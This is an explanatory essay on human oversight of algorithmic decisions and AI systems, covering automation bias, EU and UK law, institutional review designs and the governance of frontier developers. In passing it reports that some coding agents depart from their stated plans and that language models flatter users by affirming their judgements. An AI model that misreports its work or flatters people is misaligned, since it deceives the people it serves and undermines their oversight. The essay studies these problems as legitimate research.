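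Green's conclusion that oversight policies legitimise bad systems rests mainly on cases. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score cannot improve sentences if it is not allowed to change them. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective became what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

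In these cases, officials used human oversight to defend an algorithm, but the cases do not show that they would have abandoned it without that defence. Green does not compare places with and without oversight rules. *Loomis* comes closest to showing this, because the court made discretion a condition of using the score. The Detroit chief could have blamed his officers regardless of what the law said.

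Green adds that even perfect oversight would lend legitimacy to unjust systems, and he would ban police facial recognition however accurate it became. This objection concerns a system's purpose, so evidence about reviewers cannot settle it. The objection also gives some support to his remedy, public review of an algorithm before an agency may use it, even if he is wrong about reviewers.

### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

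One reason a capable person may be a poor supervisor is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led them to reject it. People who are given a machine's answer look less hard for their own. They may follow bad advice despite evidence against it, which psychologists call a commission error, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert, which is an omission error. A doctor who stopped considering sepsis until Sepsis Watch called would risk an omission error. Both experts and novices show the bias, and according to research that Green cites, it persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

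An algorithm can also influence people who do not defer to it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw risk scores gave risk more weight relative to the other factors a court should consider. Some did so without realising it. A judge might therefore reject a particular score and still give risk more weight than if they had never seen it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the other mechanism in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks that operator to check the machine. Automation can also make the rest of the job harder, while the operator's skills fade from lack of practice. Green applies this to predictive algorithms and concludes that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

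People can sometimes check work that they could not have done themselves. A programmer can run a test on code that she could not have written, and a teacher can check a proof that he would never have found. Forecasts are probably harder to check in this way, because nobody knows the right answer when they are made. The difficulty of oversight therefore depends partly on whether the reviewer can check an output without repeating the work that produced it.

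Automation bias is hard to establish when people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this problem for hiring. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so an overseer would have to apply non-discrimination law rather than the supplier's statistical measure of fairness. In discrimination cases, European courts have relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. If two lawyers can disagree about whether a shortlist discriminates, it is hard to show that the recruiter who accepted it trusted the software too much.

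### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested human oversight of AI with professionals in hiring and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-stage experiment.

In the first stage, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. In the second stage, the researchers trained models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30 per cent. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and mildly favoured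 Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 92 to about 85 per cent.

In the last stage, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

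The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model's advice, and as a group they earned no more than the professionals who had no AI.

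The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the bias against men disappeared but the bias against Italians remained. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Advice that people rarely took could reverse a bias because the 477 people in that group made about 5,700 choices between them, and a slight push on each could outweigh a slight preference for women.

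The professionals' own preferences mattered about equally in all three groups. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that people used an unbiased model as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely, a possibility that had worried them. They concluded that their subjects showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

More worryingly, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, found that professionals who used the generic model rated its fairness and accuracy no lower than users of the fair model rated theirs. The generic model's users had read a warning that it might lead them to discriminate, and had seen a table showing how much weight it gave to gender and nationality. Telling overseers about a fault evidently does not guarantee that they will rate the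 system lower.

Gaudeul and colleagues correctly conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic model. However, they compared people using the model with people deciding alone, and did not include a group in which the model decided alone. Because the professionals went against the model's advice so often, their choices were probably less biased against women than the model's own choices would have been. Oversight may therefore have reduced the discrimination without removing it.

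It is also debatable whether the experiment tested oversight. The researchers paid the professionals for picking strong performers and gave nobody the job of preventing discrimination, so this was not deliberate oversight in Gaube and colleagues' sense. The experiment shows what professionals do by default when they make the final decision. Many organisations probably rely on this default behaviour, but an appointed and trained overseer might do better.

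Interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment suggest why the default is weak. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's were correct. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. This seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

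### When a reviewer adds errors

Automation bias leads a reviewer to trust the system too much and catch few of its errors, while algorithm aversion leads a reviewer to trust it too little and override many correct outputs.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 4 per cent of them wrong, which is 400 errors. A reviewer checks every decision and catches 30 per cent of the errors, which removes 120 and leaves 280. She also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 9,600 correct decisions, which adds 192 new errors. The total is now 472, so her review increased the number of errors by 72.

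The general condition follows from the same steps. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. This is lower than *e* only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Oversight reduces errors only if the error rate times the catch rate exceeds the share of correct outputs times the wrongful override rate. In the example, the first product is 0.012 and the second is 0.0192. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 48 per cent of the errors or wrongly override only 1.25 per cent of the correct outputs.

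The condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves. The same reviewer, with the same two rates, would have these effects on 10,000 decisions by systems of different quality:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |
| 4% | 400 | 120 | 192 | 472 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |

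The reviewer reduces the errors of the worst system but nearly triples those of the best one, because a better system makes fewer errors for her to catch and produces more correct outputs for her to spoil. Bainbridge's irony makes this worse. The reviewer gets less practice as the system becomes more reliable, so her catch rate will probably fall too.

The example also shows why the number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. Green notes that European and British data protection guidance warns organisations that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. But a perfect reviewer of this system would override only 4 per cent of its decisions. The invented reviewer comes close to that, overriding 312 decisions, or about 3 per cent, yet 192 of her overrides are mistakes. Urging her to be more sceptical would probably lead her to override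 more of the system's correct decisions as well as more of its errors.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. Catching 120 errors would make up for adding 192 if each error she caught was at least 1.6 times as harmful as each one she added. In sepsis screening, a missed case can kill, while a false alarm may mean only an unnecessary test, so a reviewer who increases the number of errors could still save lives.

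She also doesn't need to review everything. Suppose the system can mark the 1,000 decisions it rates as least certain, and that these include 250 of the 400 errors. If she reviews only those, correcting errors and introducing new ones at the same rates as before, she removes 75 errors and adds 15, so the total falls from 400 to 340. Her review now reduces errors, even though she is no better at judging cases and does a tenth of the work. This only helps if the system's uncertainty ratings are a good guide to its errors, since she no longer sees mistakes in the decisions it rates as more certain.

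### Developers and their agents

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment had one applicant's grade to weigh against another's. People who oversee AI agents have to judge long sequences of actions, and the output may run to thousands of lines. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise agents that write code. They sorted what they heard into four kinds of work:

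- **Control in advance**, such as listing files that the agent must never delete.
- **Planning with the agent**, such as agreeing a design and splitting the task into small pieces.
- **Monitoring in real time**, which means watching the agent as it works and stepping in.
- **Review afterwards**, when the developer checks the finished code.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards and rarely monitored it in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that there was little to watch because the agent finished small tasks quickly. Intervening midway did not work well. One developer said that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

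Review was also hard because there was a lot of code, and the developers had trouble understanding what they had not written. When they asked an agent to fix one fault, they felt they had to check everything again in case it had changed something else. So they took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had done what its plan described, accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed summaries and outputs for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

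Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Some are more defensible than others. Tests provide evidence that does not depend on the agent's account, at least if someone other than the agent has checked that they test the right things. The plan is weaker evidence because agents sometimes depart from their plans. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is close to automation bias, and it means developers check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agents with similar training may well make the same error.

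The developers also put in more effort when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. They did much of their work before the agent started, which the invented example leaves out. Limiting what an agent can do lowers its error rate, and giving it smaller tasks makes the remaining errors easier to find. Neither measure requires the reviewer to stay alert through thousands of correct outputs.

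The study did not measure how many errors the developers caught. All 17 developers were chosen because they used agents regularly, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did Dhanorkar and colleagues. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered fairly small tasks. Real-time monitoring may matter much more when an agent works unattended for hours. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people with less experience to find oversight even harder.

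### Whether better conditions would help

A defender of human oversight can reply that most of this evidence comes from people working in poor conditions. Gaube and colleagues take roughly this view, arguing that effective oversight depends on overseers' skills and motivation, on the technology's reliability and transparency, and on the time, resources and clear responsibilities that an organisation provides. The evidence that better conditions improve oversight varies considerably by remedy.

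Training has the most disappointing record: it reduces some aspects of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Authority to override the system also does little by itself. American judges can reject any risk score, yet their overrides still tend to make outcomes worse.

Interface design looks more promising. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they committed to a preliminary decision before seeing its answer. This makes sense if the trouble with automation bias is that people stop looking for their own answer. Explanations have had mixed results. In some studies they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, but Dhanorkar and colleagues cite others in which it helped to tell people how uncertain the AI was, or what change in the facts would have changed its output.

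How an organisation divides the work may matter as much. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. The participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was strong or weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades, much like the selective review in the invented example. But they had only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, so the workshops are weak evidence about careful checking with enough time. Faas and colleagues turned the participants' requests into twelve suggestions for designers but did not measure whether following them would catch more errors.

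Laboratory tasks may also make overseers look worse than they are. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models only the information that the professionals could see. This kept the comparison clean but removed the main advantage a person may have over a model, which is knowing something the model does not. The nurses at Duke, by contrast, could read a patient's chart and talk to the physician before anyone acted on an alert. The interviewed recruiters and bankers believed that their value lay in judging each applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them almost no chance to do. They also doubted that the selected applicant characteristics and the format of the AI's advice were realistic.

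In other respects, laboratory experiments make overseers look better than they would at work. Twelve choices are too few for anyone to become bored or lose a skill, and the professionals had no manager waiting for them to finish. A loan officer in her third year of approving a reliable model's recommendations faces all the problems that Bainbridge described. It is hard to tell whether these distortions outweigh the effect of the missing information, and the answer probably differs between jobs.

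An organisation could avoid some of this guesswork by measuring its own reviewers' catch rate and wrongful override rate on past cases with known outcomes. A hospital can often do this, because later tests usually show whether a patient had the disease. The bank would find it harder, because it knows which borrowers failed to repay but never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. It therefore cannot count how many good loans its reviewer refused.

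## Oversight as a duty of institutions under the law

The EU's two main laws on automated decisions place the duty of oversight on organisations rather than on individual reviewers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, gives people rights against decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The AI Act requires companies and public bodies to make human oversight possible and to staff it. Both laws leave organisations much freedom to decide what counts as adequate review. Neither sets a target for how many errors reviewers must catch, so a bank that never measured this for its loan reviewers would not miss any legal target.

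### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

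A lot therefore depends on the word "solely". If an employee takes part in every loan refusal, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant loses the rights that come with it. This gives the bank a reason to employ a reviewer who changes nothing. European data protection authorities warn, in guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

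The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. Schufa calculated credit scores and lenders made the decisions, so Schufa arguably decided nothing itself. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Judges can therefore consider how much the score determined the outcome, even when a person formally made the decision.

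British law now has a similar test in the statute itself. Under *Section 4A Automated individual decision-making* of the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For hiring software, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that someone must review every candidate, not only those who score highly, and that having hiring managers help design the scoring model is not enough. Otherwise nobody would look at the candidates the software rejected, who have the most to gain from a review.

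The UK Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to go further. In a September 2026 report, announced in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it concluded that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, reports in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. He adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in time.

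The committee's standard is demanding. Studies of simulated sentencing have shown that a risk score can change how judges weigh a case without their noticing, so a reviewer's sincere belief that she is independent is weak evidence that she is. A record of her view made before she saw the score would be better evidence.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights would tighten the rules through powers that ministers already have under the UK GDPR, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. It would also require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The ICO was less worried and told the committee it did not think the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation". In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) expected the government to reply by 14 November 2026. Privacy International's *PI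 seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a software company might provide a lending model that a bank deploys. The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration.

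Article 14 applies mainly to providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 14 Human Oversight*). The provider either builds a measure into the system or identifies one for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

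| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Choose competent people and train them | How much they must understand |
| Automation bias | Enable overseers to stay aware of it | Train and support them | Whether awareness makes them catch more errors |
| Intervention | Let them disregard, override or stop the system | Give them authority to do so | How much time they get, and whether overriding may cost them pay |
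| Monitoring | Supply instructions for use | Follow them, and suspend use if the system appears to present a serious risk | How many errors overseers may miss |

The Act's gaps are mostly in how the deployer organises the work. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise the Act for lacking provisions on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last. They also point out that it mentions fairness only five times in 144 pages and never defines it in the binding text. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. The bank that cut its reviewer's bonus for slow work could therefore claim to comply, since she had training and a working override button. A regulator could answer that a reviewer who loses pay for being careful lacks the "necessary support", but the Act does not settle the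 point.

These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which uses the text as amended to 27 July 2026, keeps the core duty that high-risk systems must allow human oversight during operation. Until December 2027, the bank's applicants have to rely mainly on Article 22, which already applies.

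### Twelve assumptions about overseers

Vítor Bernardo and Laura Hernández work at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Their *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (September 2025) rejects twelve common assumptions and gives a counterexample to each. It is a technical briefing rather than a legal interpretation or an official policy position.

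| Assumption | Example against it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was built for | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, and the driver died |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in Britain's health service, missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The accuracy of 27 radiologists fell sharply when the AI gave wrong suggestions |
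| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score although the decision was theirs |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set English school grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control system before two fatal crashes |
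| Operators have suitable means to override | Advisers in Polish job centres had too much work, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse antidepressant treatments when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a faulty system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
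| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a score for partner violence |
| Operators are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was reportedly watching television when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Managers of Australia's Robodebt scheme put the number of debt notices above their accuracy |

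One example can show that an assumption can fail, but not how often. The evidence also varies in quality. The radiologists and clinicians took part in experiments, while the account of Watson rests on an essay on a blogging site. In Durham the worry was that officers might rely too much on the score, which is weaker evidence than a finding that they accepted wrong scores.

Several of the failures had little to do with the individual overseer's ability. A more attentive adviser in Poland would still have had too many cases and, in some offices, a manager who forbade overrides. The advisory group on school grades could not have corrected the algorithm even if it had found every fault. Bernardo and Hernández recommend that deployers treat a system as if it were acting alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and add safeguards to match. Deployers would then benefit much less from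 adding a token reviewer.

They also recommend regular outside audits, and cite an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Like a count of overrides, this figure does not measure how good the officers' judgement was, so an auditor would also need to know what happened when the system was wrong.

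### Why an organisation can comply on paper only

Polish advisers were formally allowed to override the software, but some offices told them not to. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan called this kind of gap decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, funders and the public expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. If a structure gets in the way, managers can keep it for outsiders to see and let staff carry on much as before. Managers also have a reason to discourage close inspection, which would expose the difference.

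Oversight rules seem likely to produce overseers who are formally appointed but lack the time to review cases carefully. The law requires an overseer, careful review costs money, and an inspector can check a job description much more easily than a judgement. This can happen without anyone lying. A bank can appoint a qualified reviewer in good faith, and a different manager can later set a target that leaves her two minutes per case.

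How regulators test compliance therefore matters. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist mostly confirms that the formal structure exists, which a decoupled organisation still has. An experiment can show whether the reviewer catches errors, but a regulator could not afford to run one on every system.

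Bernardo and Hernández recommend a cheaper method from airport security as a model. Software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn at once whether they spotted them. A benefits office could similarly mix old cases with known outcomes into its reviewers' normal queue. These cases would have to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, or the office would reward reviewers for rejecting everything.

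This would also help to separate decoupling from inability. If reviewers do well in a quiet test room but badly in their normal queue, decoupling explains the result, and they probably need more time or different targets. If they do badly in both places, decoupling does not explain the result, and the task may be too hard even for a sincere organisation.

### Two designs, and one welfare algorithm

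Green and the legal scholar Johann Laux both conclude that the institution around the reviewer has to do more of the work. Green's proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, moves the main decision to before an agency adopts an algorithm. It has two stages:

1. **Justification.** The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. It must not use one that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy. It must also give evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
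2. **Public review and approval.** The agency publishes the justification, and may not use the algorithm until it has passed democratic review.

Laux starts from an idea in democratic theory, that people can reasonably trust institutions designed on the assumption that officials may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. Courts and fixed terms of office are familiar examples. He calls the approach institutionalised distrust, and Bernardo and Hernández summarise its six principles:

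- **Justification:** organisations report why they need the system and what they expect from it.
- **Periodic mandates:** overseers such as auditors serve limited terms or rotate.
- **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies take part in supervision.
- **Limited competence:** each body has a narrow remit, so none can take over.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** affected people can go to court.
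- **Transparency:** the public learns how the oversight works, how it performed in tests and whether it relies on AI itself.

Suppose a city's benefits office wants to use a model that scores claims for likely overpayment. A caseworker would see the score and decide whether to suspend the payment. Under Green's first stage, the office has to ask whether the model suits the task. The model detects differences between declared income and tax records, which may indicate fraud but are also normal for seasonal workers. The office then tests its caseworkers on 1,000 closed cases, 600 of them overpayments and 400 correct payments. One group sees the scores and a comparable group does not.

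| Invented test result | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct payments wrongly suspended, out of 400 | 100 | 150 |
| Overpayments missed, out of 600 | 200 | 100 |
| Total errors | 300 | 250 |

The office can truthfully report that the score reduced errors by a sixth, but the score also caused 50 more people to lose money they were entitled to. With these figures, the score does more harm than good if wrongly suspending a payment is more than twice as bad as missing an overpayment. It could well be, since the city can often recover an overpayment later, but a tenant who misses the rent may be evicted.

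Further testing of the caseworkers would not settle this, which is the best reason for Green's second stage. In that stage, the office publishes the table, claimants' groups and taxpayers argue about it, and elected councillors vote. The councillors can make changes that a caseworker reviewing one claim at a time could not. They might reject the model, or approve it on condition that nobody loses a payment before having a chance to explain the discrepancy.

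Laux's design would require much the same report, but most of its other parts apply once the system is running. Two caseworkers might independently assess each proposed suspension. A panel with three-year terms could audit the results and order a pause, but its narrow remit would not let it rewrite the benefit rules. Claimants could sue, and the office would publish its reviewers' test results every year.

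Suppose that in the second year the tax authority changes how it reports seasonal earnings, and the model begins to flag farm workers who have done nothing wrong. The councillors' earlier vote does not protect the workers from a fault that did not exist at the time. The panel could find the fault, and a farm worker could take the office to court. But none of Laux's six principles requires elected representatives to approve the system before it starts. The two designs complement each other, since a city could use Green's approval to decide whether to start the system and Laux's principles to decide how to keep running it. Laux offers the principles as scaffolding for local arrangements and does not claim that they would make AI risk-free.

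### The people around the loop

Both designs give people formal roles but specify less about how those people deal with one another. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on human relationships as well as on the link between one person and a machine. She draws on research suggesting that professionals produce much of their expertise by working with others. She discusses relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

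The farm workers' case shows why this might matter. Each caseworker may see only one or two odd flags and take them for bad luck. If the caseworkers discuss them over lunch, they may notice that all the flags involve farms. A developer they know well enough to telephone could trace the problem to the new tax data, and a claimant could tell them about the change before anyone looked at the data. At Duke University Hospital, Sepsis Watch depended on similar relationships between nurses and physicians.

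Banks worries that AI will weaken these ties, because a confident score or a fluent answer gives professionals less reason to consult a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred these models. The study is decent evidence about chatbots, but it is little evidence about the benefits office, because risk scores don't involve flattery. Her prediction that professionals will consult each other less is reasonable, and someone could test it by counting how often they do so before and after a system is introduced.

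Relationships are also hard to write into law. A statute can require the office to hold a monthly meeting between caseworkers and developers, but decoupling suggests that the meeting may become a formality. Protecting the time staff already spend talking to each other is probably more useful, since an efficiency target can easily remove that time.

### Delay and capture

One objection to prior approval is that it delays useful systems. While a hospital waits for permission to use a good sepsis alert, patients may die whom the alert would have saved, and nobody will know who they were. Approval is also difficult because, as Ludlam and colleagues note, developers keep updating AI systems after release. A review body could either approve a version that is soon replaced or face a queue of new ones.

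Supporters of review have a partial answer. Green directs his proposal at high-stakes government decisions, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants lighter duties for low-risk systems. An agency could also run a model during the review without acting on its output, to collect some of the evidence that reviewers need. Updates could go through without a new vote unless they changed the system's purpose or its results on a fixed set of test cases. Review would still delay the benefits of a good system, and the case for waiting is weaker where mistakes are easy to reverse or the existing human decisions are very poor.

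England's 2020 school grades are some evidence that skipping review does not always save time. The pandemic had cancelled exams, and the regulator Ofqual had only months to find another way to produce grades. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students fared worst. According to Bernardo and Hernández, the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. After public protests, the government abandoned the algorithm's A-level grades within days of their release. An open review in the spring might have led to the same decision with much less disruption, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

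The other objection is capture, in which a review body comes to serve the organisations it is supposed to check. This can happen without corruption, because reviewers may depend on a supplier for technical information or hope to work for it later. Ludlam and colleagues add that a single regulator for every sector could lack specialist knowledge, which would probably make the regulator more dependent on the companies that have that knowledge.

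Several of Laux's principles are meant to prevent this. Fixed terms give a supplier less time to cultivate a reviewer, several reviewers are harder to win over than one, and a court can hear a complaint that a friendly panel has ignored. But reviewers who rotate take their experience with them, and a group can hide who was responsible for a bad decision. Rotation also does little if every new member inherits the same assumptions. Bernardo and Hernández warn that institutionalised distrust may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased, and the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did tend to put their employer's interests above fairness.

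There is little evidence on how review works in practice, and much of it concerns bodies that lacked power rather than bodies that were captured. Ofqual's advisory group could not alter the algorithm. England's health care regulator raised concerns about Babylon's symptom checker in 2018, when patients were already using it, and a BBC investigation in 2020 found that it still could not consistently identify critical symptoms. Neither case tests Green's proposal for a public body that can refuse permission before anyone depends on the system. But they suggest that reviewers who can only advise, or who arrive after launch, may find real faults without getting them fixed.

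## Who can stop a company that builds frontier AI

A city council could refuse to let its benefits office use a risk score. Frontier developers in the United States and Europe need no such permission to train a model, so the decision to start, continue or stop lies mainly with the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions about this in public:

1. Which people in the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is answerable when it goes ahead?
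2. Which outsiders review that choice, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do if AI systems start producing new AI too quickly for people to check?

A satisfactory answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of independent observers. If a company has done neither, Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather it said so than described a process. They find it most informative to know how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. They prefer this number to a count of stops, since many stops could mean either watchful supervision or careless earlier work.

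### Named owners, supervisors and clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose one measure for each question. For the question about insiders, they propose that the company name an owner for every consequential decision and record the evidence and objections. The company must write the record before it acts, note whether anyone can still undo the decision, and later add what happened. The record has to cover early choices, such as which incidents staff classed as minor, because the company has already made most of the important decisions by the time of a release. The pay and promotion of the person who objects must not depend on the decision going ahead.

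A company could adopt this halfway by logging objections after it has decided, or by keeping a record that has no consequences. Too much personal exposure also does harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and an executive could similarly choose the option that is easiest to defend. They therefore propose that reviewers judge whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than how things turned out.

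One proposal is to place an independent supervisory team inside the developer, with an employee's level of access and funding from a pool that all participating developers pay into. The team could halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated testing environment). It would take concerns to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A weaker version keeps the title of supervisor but lets the company choose the staff, end the contract, or write the list so narrowly that it never applies.

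Principal–agent theory explains why these details matter. It covers situations in which one person or organisation, the principal, relies on another, the agent, that knows more and may want something different. A board relies on executives to tell it whether a model is safe, and those executives may gain from an early launch. The public relies on governments, which rely on the developers. A supervisor narrows the gap in knowledge but is also an agent, since it needs the company's cooperation to see anything and outsiders can't easily judge its work. Whoever pays and dismisses the supervisor can influence whether it serves the company or the public when their interests conflict.

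The measure for the third question is a pair of published clocks. One records how long a system took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release. The other records how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents it had fixed beforehand. Suppose that a company builds a new model every 90 days and that one team needs 120 days to check each:

| Model | Ready on day | Review finished on day | Delay |
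|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 210 | 120 days |
| 2 | 180 | 330 | 150 days |
| 3 | 270 | 450 | 180 days |
| 4 | 360 | 570 | 210 days |

A second team would hold the delay at 120 days, but the company would still finish model 2 a month before the review of model 1 was complete. Whether that is dangerous depends on which questions the review has yet to settle. Rosenbacke and colleagues call these unsettled questions review debt, and accept that a long review can be poor and a short one excellent. So they also ask each developer to publish, in advance, what it must complete before taking the next step. If these measures are only partly carried out, the company starts timing the build too late, leaves the hard questions out of the review, or presents a good ratio as proof of safety.

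The measures also draw on research into high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous and complex systems with unusually few failures. Their staff tend to treat near misses as information about the whole system, stay close to daily operations, protect people who disagree, and interrupt routine work when a risk appears. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Having a named owner at the top helps little if a junior employee is the first to notice a problem and keeps quiet.

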